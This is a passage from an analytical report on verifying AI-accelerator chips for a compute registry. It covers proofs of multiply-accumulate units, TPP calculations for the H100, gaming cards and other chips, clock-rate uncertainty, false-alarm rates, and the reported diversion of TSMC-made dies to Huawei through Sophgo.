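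Bücher and colleagues' own program, AppGNN, deletes some gates from exact training circuits so that they look more like approximate ones. This raised the average on the evolved adders to 81%. Adding one simple family of approximate adders to GNN-RE's training data instead raised it to 89.6%. This is fairly hopeful for a registry, because inspectors could keep adding examples as new designs arrive.

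GNN-RE lost less accuracy on approximate multipliers, which matter more here. But AppGNN was 14.2 percentage points less accurate than GNN-RE on evolved multipliers, so a change that improves accuracy on one kind of circuit can reduce it on another.

### Proving that a block multiplies and adds

Neural network labels and matches based on a few simulated inputs are guesses. A proof has to cover every possible input, and for a small block, a computer can try them all. *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (Gorodecky, 2026) describes replacement multiply-accumulate units for a tiny open-source chip. Gorodecky simulated all 2²⁴ input combinations, about 17 million, and also ran a formal equivalence proof.

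Testing every input combination quickly becomes impractical as inputs get wider. A unit that multiplies two 16-bit whole numbers and adds a 32-bit running sum has 64 input bits, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. At a billion combinations per second, the test would take about 585 years.

Algebra avoids the need to try every combination. Suppose the inputs are A, B and C and the output is S. The reviewer wants to show that S − A × B − C is always zero. The software writes each number as a sum of its bits, so A becomes a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ and so on. It then works backwards from the outputs and replaces each gate's output with a formula in its inputs:

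- AND becomes xy
- XOR becomes x + y − 2xy
- NOT becomes 1 − x

A bit is always 0 or 1, so the software can also replace x² with x. If every term cancels by the time the software reaches the inputs, the block is a correct multiply-accumulate unit. A full adder with inputs x, y and z keeps the expression short, because twice its carry bit plus its sum bit equals x + y + z. But synthesis tools often merge the adders with nearby logic, and then the expression can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

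Another method compares the block with a trusted multiplier. The software connects both circuits to the same inputs and uses a logic solver to search for an input that makes their outputs differ. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the two circuits compute the same function. This works best when the circuits have a similar internal structure.

Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) use a graph neural network to find a multiplier for this comparison. Their program, *ReVEAL*, divides the multiplier being checked into three stages, which create the partial products, reduce them to two rows, and add those rows. It works out the design of each stage from the lowest and highest output bits, chooses a matching multiplier from a library of 64 per word length, and passes the pair to solvers. A wrong guess by the network can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the solvers still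 have to show that the circuits are equivalent.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on multipliers of 32 to 60 bits and tested the whole program on 256 optimised multipliers of 64 and 128 bits. The program proved 255 of them correct within an hour each, while the best of three older algebraic programs proved 191. It identified the first two stages of the multiplier correctly every time. For the final adder, its top guess was right in 85% of cases, and one of its top three was right in 98%. In one experiment, the solver took about 3 seconds with the right partner multiplier and more than 5,000 seconds with one that had the wrong kind of final adder.

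These multipliers are much wider than those in AI accelerators, which is encouraging. However, Chen and colleagues tested the program on circuits they already knew were complete multipliers. The circuits handled only whole numbers, and multiply-accumulate units were left to future work. Floating-point units are harder to verify because they also have to align their inputs, round the result and handle special cases, and each manufacturer may do this a little differently.

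A registry may not need to prove all of that, because it only has to count multiplications. The core of a standard 16-bit floating-point unit multiplies two 11-bit numbers, which gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, input combinations. A computer can try them all quickly. The reviewer could prove this part completely, then trace the product through the alignment circuits to an adder without proving that every rounding is correct.

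### Small tests and weak evidence

The test circuits in this research are tiny compared with an accelerator. The largest collection of GNN-RE training data that Bücher and colleagues list has 19 circuits and 51,472 gates in total. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If half of them are in memory cells, and each remaining gate or storage element uses ten transistors on average, its netlist has about 4 billion entries, almost 80,000 times as many as the collection has gates.

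Larger tests exist for other tasks. Pan, Dong and colleagues (2025) built *RELIC-GNN* to find the few registers that hold a circuit's control state, and tested it on 19 netlists ranging from 84 gates to 1.3 million. The largest took up to 16 hours on a desktop computer, and two older programs had no result after 24 hours. RELIC-GNN found all ten control registers in that netlist, but only 0.58% of the registers it flagged were control registers, so an analyst would have had to check about 1,700.

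In the worst case, the program's running time grows with the square of the number of registers. The H100's netlist is about 3,000 times as large, so the same computer could need nine million times as long, or about 17,000 years. A reviewer therefore has to divide a large chip into parts before using methods like these.

It is also hard to know how far to trust the published results. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce only seven of 187 papers, but they could test only 18, and most of the others had published no code or data. Eleven of the 18 failed, mainly because the test circuits, labels or scoring tools were missing. These included GNN-RE, AppGNN and the method HAL uses to recover registers. The iPhone study was one of the seven that succeeded. A registry couldn't rely on the accuracy claimed in the eleven papers without repeating the tests, although the original results may still be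 correct.

Karadağ and colleagues' other criticism is more serious for this use. They found that almost all the algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which analysts rarely get from photographs of a chip. Some also assume that the analyst already has perfectly separated modules or knows which wire carries which bit. Others succeeded on netlists that contained only arithmetic, or on ones where the synthesis tool had not merged logic across module boundaries. GNN-RE is their example of the latter. Many programs also need hand-tuned settings, and researchers have not joined the separate steps into one automatic process.

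### What a registry makes easier

Much of this trouble comes from analyzing a chip without its designer's help. A registry would receive the cell library from the factory and the netlist from the designer, so the netlist would have no imaging errors. The layout-versus-schematic check could confirm that the netlist matches the registered layout, and the layout would also show the position of every gate.

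The registry could also require designers to keep module boundaries in the file and to state which blocks multiply, in which formats and how many times per cycle. The reviewer could then check a specific claim, which is much easier than working out what an unknown block does.

A designer might leave some multipliers off the list, so the reviewer would also need to search the rest of the chip. Counting full adders there gives a rough limit on how many multipliers it could contain. The textbook circuit for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers uses n² − n one-bit adders, which is 110 for the 11-digit multiplier in a 16-bit floating-point unit. At 1.83 gigahertz, a TPP of 1,600 requires about 27,300 of these units, which contain 3 million one-bit adders in total. More efficient multipliers may need only half as many, and narrower formats also change the number. If the undeclared part of a chip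 has only 100,000 full adders, it is very unlikely to contain a large array of ordinary multipliers.

Several problems would remain:

- **Merged logic.** If the synthesis tool has optimised across module boundaries, one gate may belong to two blocks at once.
- **Unfamiliar formats.** *Network-Guided Automated Synthesis of MAC Units for Neural Network Inference* (2026) describes software that chooses number formats and circuits to suit particular neural networks. A fixed library would not contain many of the resulting units.
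- **Several modes.** One unit may multiply 16-bit numbers in one mode and twice as many 8-bit numbers in another, and the reviewer has to find every mode.
- **Deliberate obfuscation.** Most of these methods rely on patterns that a designer could disguise.

### Proving one tile and counting the copies

Accelerators are large mainly because they repeat the same parts. A reviewer can therefore analyse one tile, meaning one copy of the repeated block, and multiply the result by the number of copies. The procedure has five steps:

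1. Find the smallest repeated block in the layout that contains complete multiply-accumulate units. In a systolic array, this could be a single unit. In a GPU, it could be a tensor core, or a whole processor core if the place-and-route software has mixed the tensor cores with other logic.
2. Extract the netlist of one copy and prove how many multiply-accumulate steps it can complete per cycle in each number format. A unit may take several cycles to finish one step but start a new one every cycle. In that case, it counts as one step per cycle.
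3. Confirm that the other copies compute the same function. If the file stores the block once and refers to it many times, this takes almost no work. Otherwise, the reviewer runs an equivalence check on each copy.
4. Check the connections around the copies. If two units share an input that only one of them can use at a time, they can't both run at full speed.
5. Add up the steps per cycle for all the copies, including any different kinds of tile.

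Google's first TPU would need only one proof for its 65,536 units. A tensor core in an H100 would take more work to check. It has roughly 250,000 to 500,000 gates if each of its 512 multiply-accumulate units has 500 to 1,000. That is within the range of the largest research tests, and the reviewer can divide the tensor core further because it is made up of repeated units.

The third step is necessary because copies that do the same arithmetic may contain different gates. Design software often adjusts gates to suit the wiring around each copy, and a designer can vary the copies on purpose. One of Gorodecky's two replacement designs uses a different arithmetic structure in each row of the array, which saves 4 to 6% of the logic area of a unit. For that design, the reviewer would have to prove one unit from each row. Checking ordinary copies should be fairly quick, since solvers work well on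 circuits with nearly the same structure, and many computers can share the work.

### The H100 as an example

According to Nvidia, the server version of the H100 has 528 working tensor cores, each able to do 512 multiply-accumulate operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle. In a registry, the reviewer would get the number of tensor cores on the die from the layout and the number of operations per core from the netlist.

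528 × 512 = 270,336 steps per cycle

At a clock rate of about 1.83 gigahertz, the TPP is:

2 × 270,336 × 1.83 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 15,830

In 8-bit mode, each tensor core completes 1,024 steps per cycle, so the TPP is the same. This TPP matches the figure in Nvidia's datasheet.

But the full die has 576 tensor cores, so the calculation from the design files is:

2 × 576 × 512 × 1.83 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 17,270

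This full-die maximum is 9% higher than the product's TPP because Nvidia switches off 12 of the die's 144 processor cores. The gap is larger for other products made from the same die design.

| Version | Working tensor cores | TPP | Share of full-die maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full die | 576 | 17,270 | 100% |
| H100, server module | 528 | 15,830 | 92% |
| H100, plug-in card | 456 | 12,100 | 70% |
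| H20 | Fewer than 528 | 2,368 | 14% |

Manufacturers switch off units partly because large dies often have defects. In a simple model, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. The H100's die covers 8.14 square centimetres, so at an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 44% of dies would have no defects. If the product uses only 132 of the 144 cores, Nvidia can also sell many of the defective dies. Some of the disabled units on sold chips are therefore broken and could never be switched on, while others may work.

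Companies also switch off working units so that they can sell one design at several prices or stay below an export limit. By Nvidia's figures, the H20's general-purpose units reach 66% of the H100's 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, but its matrix rate is only 15% of the H100's. The general-purpose and matrix units are in the same processor cores, so switching off whole cores would have reduced both rates by about the same proportion. Nvidia must also have limited the matrix arithmetic inside the cores that still work. A reviewer who knew only the number of working cores would greatly overestimate the H20's TPP.

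The choice between the two figures makes no practical difference for the H100, because both are more than three times the main US threshold of 4,800. It would matter for a smaller chip. If a company sold a product with a TPP of 4,500 and, like Nvidia, had switched off one-twelfth of the units, the full-die maximum would be about 4,910, which is above the threshold.

### How the clock rate affects the result

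The number of units can be exact, but the clock rate is an estimate until someone measures it. At 1.83 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 0.546 nanoseconds, so a signal must cross the critical path, the slowest route from one storage element to the next, within that time.

*Network-Guided Automated Synthesis of MAC Units for Neural Network Inference* attributes most of the critical-path delay in accelerators for trained models to the multiply-accumulate circuits. If that holds for the chip under review, timing the tile the reviewer has already extracted should give a good first estimate of the clock speed. A slower path elsewhere could still limit that speed, unless the arithmetic has its own clock.

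The reviewer has to calculate the clock rate from the registered netlist rather than assume it matches that of a similar chip. Gorodecky's other replacement unit does the same arithmetic as the original but shortens the whole chip's critical path by 14%. The chip could therefore run about 16% faster, which would raise its TPP by the same percentage without adding multipliers.

Voltage changes the result too. A common approximation for the delay of a gate is:

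delay ∝ V ÷ (V − Vₜ)^1.3

V is the supply voltage and Vₜ is the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct. If Vₜ is 0.3 volts, raising the supply from 0.75 to 0.85 volts allows a clock rate about 15% higher. But the power used for switching is proportional to V² × f, where f is the clock rate, so it rises by 47%. A 700-watt module would need more than 1,000 watts. If the manufacturer has set a low clock rate to save power, a buyer with better cooling may be able to raise it.

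Dies made from the same design also differ in speed. Factories supply separate timing data for slow, typical and fast transistors, and a designer who wants to sell most of the dies has to set a clock rate that the slower ones can reach. Without a fixed definition of the highest workable clock rate used in the full-die maximum, two reviewers could get different TPPs from the same netlist. A treaty could specify typical transistors at the highest voltage the factory allows for continuous use, with a stated limit on power.

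In many cases, the reviewer can avoid estimating the clock rate by working backwards from the threshold. The clock rate at which a design reaches a TPP of T is:

f = T × 10¹² ÷ (2 × N × b)

N is the number of steps per cycle and b is the bit length. The full H100 die has an N of 294,912 for 16-bit numbers, so it reaches 4,800 at 0.51 gigahertz. Any sensible estimate of clock speed for a chip made on its process would be higher, so the H100 is clearly above 4,800. Google's first TPU, with 65,536 8-bit units, is clearly below it, since it would have to run at 4.6 gigahertz to reach 4,800, more than six times its actual rate.

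If the clock estimate could be wrong by 15% in either direction, a design with an estimated TPP below about 4,170 can't reach the 4,800 threshold, and one above about 5,650 can't fall below it. Between those figures, the reviewer needs a better timing estimate or a measurement of a finished chip.

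## Chips that resemble AI accelerators

Two of Nvidia's gaming graphics cards have a TPP in this uncertain range. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, and the RTX 4090 D, a version for the Chinese market, about 4,707. The US threshold of 4,800 falls between them, although Nvidia makes both from the same die design. Like accelerators, these cards have tensor cores, but they lack HBM and fast links to other chips. Many other products share some features with accelerators, so a reviewer needs to know which features best distinguish accelerators.

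### Gaming cards

The die in both cards, the AD102, has 76.3 billion transistors on 609 square millimetres and uses a 5-nanometre-class process. It has 144 processor cores with four tensor cores each. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia switches on 128 of the processor cores in the RTX 4090 and 114 in the RTX 4090 D. A table in 3dtested's *Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance* lists 512 and 456 tensor cores, with the same top clock rate of 2.52 gigahertz. Each tensor core completes 128 multiply-accumulate steps on 16-bit numbers per cycle, so the TPP figures are:

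- RTX 4090: 2 × 512 × 128 × 2.52 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 5,285
- RTX 4090 D: 2 × 456 × 128 × 2.52 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 4,707
- Full die: 2 × 576 × 128 × 2.52 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 5,945

A registry that used the full-die maximum could decide easily, because the die would still be above 4,800 even if the true clock rate were 15% lower.

Tom's Hardware's *Leaker says Nvidia's RTX 4090D to use hamstrung GPU variant* argued before the card's launch that Nvidia couldn't slow only the tensor cores, because their number depends on the number of processor cores. Nvidia did switch off whole processor cores, 11% of them, and 3dtested reports that the card was only 5% slower in games on average. In the next generation, Nvidia limited the matrix arithmetic separately. 3dtested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* describes a card with otherwise virtually the same specifications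 as the RTX 5090, so counting working cores would not reveal the limit. Its AI rate is 2,375 trillion operations per second, down from 3,352. These are sparse 4-bit rates, so the TPP fell from about 6,700 to 4,750.

The RTX 4090 D has a total processing performance below 4,800, but its performance density is 7.7, above the 5.92 threshold in paragraph .a of the US entry. It falls outside the entry only because Nvidia neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

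The RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D both have 24 gigabytes of graphics memory on 384 data lines, according to 3dtested's *Nvidia launches China-specific RTX 4090D Dragon GPU*. Their memory bandwidth is 1,008 gigabytes per second, about 30% of the H100's. Their only link is a PCIe port, which carries 32 gigabytes per second each way. The lack of HBM and fast links makes the cards look less capable than they are. They are poor value for very large training runs, but an RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's arithmetic throughput.

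### Phone, laptop and robot processors

A chip can have an AI block and a high performance density without being an AI accelerator. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has an AI block that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 280, and its graphics cores add about 70. The total of 350 is less than a quarter of 1,600, the lowest TPP in the US entry. But the die covers only about 104 square millimetres, so its performance density is 3.4, higher than the 2.9 of Nvidia's H20.

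Laptop processors are getting closer to the threshold. Apple's M1 Max, from 2021, had a TPP of about 510. The graphics cores in AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, from 2025, perform about 59 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its AI block performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a combined TPP of about 1,350.

Some chips for other small devices already have a TPP above 1,600. Nvidia's GB10, sold in a small desktop computer, performs about 500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. The Jetson T5000, a module for robots, performs about 1,035 trillion, for a TPP of 4,140. Neither has HBM. A rule that cleared every chip for laptops, desktops or robots would soon clear chips with a higher TPP than the H20.

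### Scientific processors with HBM

Fujitsu designed the A64FX for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The chip has 8.8 billion transistors on a 7-nanometre process, four stacks of HBM with a total bandwidth of 1,024 gigabytes per second, and ten ports on the die for links to other processors. A reviewer who looked only at the edges of the die could easily take it for an accelerator.

The arithmetic gives a different answer. Each of the 48 computing cores performs 32 operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle at 2.2 gigahertz:

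48 × 32 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 64 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 216

The rate doubles each time the bit length halves, so the TPP is also 216 for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. An H100's TPP is 73 times as high. But Fugaku has 158,976 of these processors, with a combined TPP of about 34 million, which is equal to that of about 2,170 H100s. A registry should therefore keep a record of the TPP of the chips it clears, because someone may later have to calculate the total for a whole cluster.

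Intel's Xeon Max 9480 is harder to classify. It joins four dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each, made on a 10-nanometre-class process, and four stacks of HBM. Intel sells it as a general-purpose processor for scientific computing, but each of its 56 cores has a small matrix unit that completes 1,024 multiply-add steps on 8-bit numbers per cycle. The result depends on which of Intel's clock rates the reviewer uses to calculate the chip's throughput.

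| Clock rate | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GHz, guaranteed base rate | 1,743 | 1.1 |
| 2.6 GHz, highest with all cores active | 2,386 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 GHz, highest for a few cores | 3,211 | 2.0 |

The chip would meet the thresholds in paragraph .b at 3.5 gigahertz but narrowly miss them at 2.6 gigahertz, although its TPP would still be slightly higher than the H20's. The middle row seems the fairest, because the chip can't run all its matrix units at 3.5 gigahertz at once. Heavy matrix work may lower the clock rate further.

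A high 64-bit rate doesn't prove that a chip is a harmless scientific one, even though neural networks don't need such long numbers. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* gives the RTX 4090 D only 1.15 trillion 64-bit operations per second, 1/256 of its 16-bit rate. The A64FX's 64-bit rate is a quarter of its 16-bit rate. But AMD's MI250X, the chip in the American supercomputer Frontier, is fast at both, with 47.9 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its general-purpose units and 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its matrix units. The 16-bit rate gives it a TPP of about 6,130.

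### Switches, programmable chips and miners

Nvidia's third-generation NVSwitch connects the H100s in a server. It has 25.1 billion transistors on 294 square millimetres, and its 64 ports together carry 1,600 gigabytes per second each way, 3.6 times as much as an H100's links. It can add up numbers from several GPUs as they pass through, but only at about 0.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, a TPP of 13. Some network chips also have HBM. Broadcom's Jericho2 uses it to store packets waiting to leave. Treaty drafters may still want to track switches, since large clusters need them, but should list them separately from accelerators.

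FPGAs and similar programmable chips are harder to classify because the customer configures part of the circuit. AMD's Versal VC1902, made on a 7-nanometre process, has 37 billion transistors and 400 fixed processors that AMD calls AI engines. Each engine completes 128 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations per cycle at up to 1.3 gigahertz, which gives the 400 engines a combined TPP of about 1,065. Another 1,968 arithmetic blocks add about 110.

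The customer can also build multipliers from the chip's 900,000 or so lookup tables, which are small memories that can imitate any gate. If one 8-bit multiply-accumulate unit takes 90 tables and runs at 500 megahertz, using all the tables this way adds only about 80 to the chip's TPP, bringing the total to about 1,250. The reviewer can't know which configuration a customer will load, but can work out the best one for AI and use its TPP.

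Bitcoin miners contain a different kind of repetitive arithmetic. Bitmain's BM1387, a 16-nanometre chip from 2016, has 114 identical cores that each compute one hash (a sort of digital fingerprint) per cycle. By a textbook count, one hash requires about 1,200 additions of 32-bit numbers, so the chip could contain more than 4 million one-bit adders. An array of ordinary 16-bit multipliers with a TPP of 1,600 needs only about 3 million, so a reviewer who counted only adders would mistake the miner for an AI accelerator. The netlist shows that the miner lacks the grids of AND gates that feed the adders in a multiplier, so its TPP is zero.

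A chip sold for cryptocurrency mining can also have an AI accelerator's layout. In 2021 Nvidia sold a card called the CMP 170HX for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose mining depended on memory bandwidth. The card had HBM and used the die of the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, with about half of the processor cores switched on. A registry that accepted the card's stated purpose would have cleared the A100's layout.

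### Accelerators without the usual features

Groq's first chip and Alibaba's Hanguang 800 have no HBM, and the transistor screen would miss both. Groq's chip has 230 megabytes of on-die memory, which it can read at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, far faster than any HBM. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need at least 305 of these chips, so the links between them are essential.

Cerebras makes its WSE-3 from almost an entire wafer. The factory prints 84 identical fields and wires them together instead of sawing them apart. The chip covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 4 trillion transistors, 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and no HBM. It spreads its arithmetic over 900,000 cores of about 0.05 square millimetres each and has no large multiplier array.

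If each core completes eight 16-bit steps per cycle, and the clock runs at 1.1 gigahertz as in the previous model, the TPP is:

2 × 900,000 × 8 × 1.1 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 253,000

That is about the same as 16 H100s, the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Cerebras advertises a rate almost eight times as high, which probably includes the speedup from skipping zeros. A reviewer who mistook the layout of one printed field for a complete die would calculate a TPP of only about 3,000.

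Some designers put the arithmetic inside the memory blocks. For example, the American start-up d-Matrix advertises 2,400 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a card with two packages, which gives each package a TPP of at least 9,600. Software that sorts a die into "memory" and "logic" could label these blocks as memory and leave their arithmetic out of the count, so the reviewer should check what unusual memory blocks compute as well as how many bits they store.

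### The chips compared

The table lists the chips in order of TPP. Link speeds are for one direction, and the figures for the WSE-3 and the Versal are estimates.

| Chip | Process and size | Memory | Links | TPP | Misleading feature | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmain BM1387 | 16 nm, size unpublished | No external memory | Slow control signals | 0 | Millions of adders in identical cores | No multipliers |
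| Nvidia NVSwitch | 5 nm class, 294 mm² | On-chip buffers | 1,600 GB/s | 13 | Very fast links | Arithmetic rate |
| Fujitsu A64FX | 7 nm, 8.8 billion transistors | HBM, 1,024 GB/s | 70 GB/s | 216 | HBM and links | Arithmetic rate in every format |
| Apple A17 Pro | 3 nm, 104 mm² | 51 GB/s | No processor links | 350 | AI block and high density | Total arithmetic rate |
| AMD Versal VC1902 | 7 nm, 37 billion transistors | 102 GB/s | 180 GB/s | 1,250 | Large array of AI engines | Rate in the best configuration |
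| Intel Xeon Max 9480 | 10 nm class, 1,600 mm² | HBM, 1,638 GB/s | 320 GB/s | 1,743 to 3,211 | General-purpose cores | Clock rate under matrix work |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D | 5 nm class, 609 mm² | 1,008 GB/s | 32 GB/s | 4,707 | Product figure below 4,800 | Full-die maximum of 5,945 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5 nm class, 609 mm² | 1,008 GB/s | 32 GB/s | 5,285 | No HBM or fast links | Arithmetic rate |
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm, 725 mm² | On-chip, 80,000 GB/s | 240 GB/s | 6,000 | No HBM | Arithmetic rate |
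| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm, 46,225 mm² | On-chip, 21 million GB/s | About 150 GB/s | 253,000 | No HBM or large array | Total for the whole wafer |

### A decision order

The reviewer should measure arithmetic first because it is the only feature that a chip must have to do a lot of AI computing. A test for HBM would wrongly flag the A64FX and miss the WSE-3, and a test for fast links would rank the NVSwitch above every accelerator in the table. Memory and links come second because they affect how useful the arithmetic is. The reviewer should consider the chip's stated purpose last because the designer can change it without changing the chip.

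With the US thresholds, the order would work like this:

1. **Capability.** Calculate the full-die maximum for the whole package. At 4,800 or more, treat the chip as an accelerator, whatever else it has or lacks. If it is below 1,600 even after allowing for an error in the clock rate, clear the chip but record its TPP.
2. **Memory and links.** Between 1,600 and 4,800, look for HBM, on-chip memory of comparable bandwidth, or links for joining many processors. A chip with any of these counts as an accelerator.
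3. **Declared purpose.** If the chip has none of them, the designer may apply for an exemption and must provide evidence of who buys the product. The exemption covers that product and not every future use of the die.

Under this order, the A17 Pro, A64FX, Versal, NVSwitch and Bitcoin miner are cleared on capability. The Xeon Max counts as an accelerator because of its HBM, although it is a processor. At 2.6 gigahertz, it has the same TPP as an H20. The Jetson T5000, which has ordinary memory and network ports, would go to the third step.

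The first step would classify only a few gaming dies as AI accelerators. In Nvidia's RTX 40 and RTX 50 series, only the largest die in each exceeds 4,800. The next largest reach about 3,340 and 3,600, so the third step could exempt them.

### Why a design doesn't show its market

A reviewer can't tell from a layout whether a chip qualifies for the US exemption for products outside the data-centre market, because companies sell the same die in several markets. Nvidia uses the AD104 die in both the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The L4 falls under paragraph .a of the export-control entry. The RTX 4070 Ti has a higher total processing performance (TPP), about 2,570, and a higher performance density, but it falls outside the entry because it is sold for gaming. Nvidia also sells the AD102 die in more than one market, including in the L40S, a data-centre card.

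A layout does contain some hints. The AD102 has display outputs and ray-tracing units, which a data centre seldom needs, while the H100 has no display outputs. But Nvidia still used the AD102 in the L40S, a data-centre card, and a designer could add a display output to an accelerator at little cost.

The products differ mostly in their circuit board, cooling, firmware, price and contract. For example, Nvidia's software licence for gaming cards forbids most use in data centres. This is good evidence of the company's intent, but it doesn't prevent a buyer from putting the cards in a server.

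The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't try to infer a chip's purpose from its design either. Morrison Foerster explains that the bureau's presumption for factories covers the chip's data-centre purpose as well as its classification.

The November 2026 rule goes further by covering how data centres use their chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP on remote computing for certain foreign companies also applies to chips already in data centres abroad. About 2,270 RTX 4090s would reach that limit. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is excluded if the operator files with the Bureau. The same chip can therefore be inside or outside this control depending on its customers and their software. A treaty with a purpose test should apply it at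 the data centre or to sales records, where inspectors can check it.

### No published test of a classifier

A limited search of the research literature found no published test of software that distinguishes AI accelerators from other chips using their layouts or netlists. Most research on machine learning for chips has other aims. *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021), a survey of the field, cites programs that predict a design's timing and resource use, congestion in its wiring, or the speed of a hardware accelerator on different platforms. Such programs could help estimate a clock rate, but they don't identify what kind of chip a file describes. Programs that label adders, multipliers and other blocks come closer, but their published accuracy is for blocks or gates, not whole chips.

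A useful test would need whole designs from many companies. Its developers should keep all the designs of some companies out of the training data, because a classifier trained on one Nvidia GPU may recognise the next one by its similar cores. They would also need to count designs rather than products, since the RTX 4090, RTX 4090 D and L40S share one layout.

The small number of accelerator designs limits what any test can prove. If a classifier misses none of n accelerators, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. A perfect score on 50 designs would be compatible with a miss rate of 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 designs, and they would have to resemble the ones that companies submit later.

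### What a 2% false-alarm rate would mean

Almost all chip designs are for something other than AI, so even a screen with a 2% false-alarm rate could be wrong about most of the designs it flags. Nobody publishes a worldwide count of new designs, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose factories start making 5,000 new designs a year and 50 are accelerators. A screen that wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,950 would produce 99 false alarms. If it caught 95% of the accelerators, it would flag 47 or 48 of them, so only about a third of all flags would be correct.

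The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of designs that are accelerators, d is the share of accelerators the screen flags, and f is the share of other designs it flags. With p = 0.01, d = 0.95 and f = 0.02, about 32% of flagged designs are accelerators.

That workload seems manageable, since 99 false alarms would occupy four or five reviewers for a year if each took one reviewer two weeks to clear. The two or three accelerators the screen missed would matter more, because a factory can make hundreds of thousands of chips from one design. A false alarm rate of 10%, or 495 a year, would be reasonable if it meant missing almost no accelerators.

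Inspectors could reduce false alarms by first setting aside designs that use old processes. If 1,000 of the 5,000 designs used newer processes, and these included all 50 accelerators, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 19 false alarms. About 71% of flags would be correct. The US presumption for factories starts with the same test. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, quotes the official aim of excluding "the substantial number of low-risk transactions" that the presumption could catch.

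A second automatic check would probably flag the same gaming, laptop and robot chips by mistake, because these chips contain matrix units. It would therefore remove fewer false alarms than a check whose errors were independent of the first's, which would cut 99 false alarms to about two if it also had a 2% false-alarm rate. People would have to decide most of the remaining cases. They could save time by keeping their findings for each die, since companies often submit a corrected version of a design and a reviewer would then need to examine only the changes.

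## How capability can be understated, and what would reveal it

The error rates above are for designers who aren't trying to deceive the reviewer. At least one TSMC customer apparently was, and that case is the best public evidence of what a design review would have to catch.

### The Sophgo dies

In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, writes that the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered AI dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products. By his account, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator in October 2024 and found that TSMC had made its computing die, although the United States had banned such sales to Huawei since 2020. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Sophgo denies any business with Huawei. Clarke, in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, notes that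 Sophgo was not on the US restricted list at the time.

Moolenaar writes of "millions" of dies and roughly $500 million worth of wafers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the alleged total at more than 2 million chips, and Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*, an aggregator's summary, mentions an estimate of nearly 3 million dies. The wafer value is consistent with the lower figure of 2 million. According to Epoch AI, each of the two computing dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next model, has an area of about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, Sophgo would have bought 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies. If there were 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 51% of the dies, or about 2 million, would have no defects.

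TechInsights identified the factory, but the link to Sophgo came from orders placed with TSMC. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* relays a Reuters report that Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in the 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. TSMC writes in its annual report for 2025 that it warned US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a restricted company might have obtained one type of chip made for a customer.

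Accounts of who made the 910B still conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* attributes it entirely to SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer. TechInsights' physical evidence of a TSMC die is stronger, and Huawei may have used dies from both manufacturers. *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* (Zlatev, 2025) reports that a later teardown found a TSMC die in the 910C too.

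TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to Tweakers' *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*, a Dutch summary of a Reuters report. That figure may be the legal maximum. Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, reports that the Commerce Department fined Applied Materials, an equipment maker, twice the value of its illegal shipments, the most the law allows. By the same rule, shipments worth $500 million would bring a maximum fine of $1 billion. Neither TSMC nor the US government appears to have announced a penalty or settlement by early December 2026.

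### What a review would have caught

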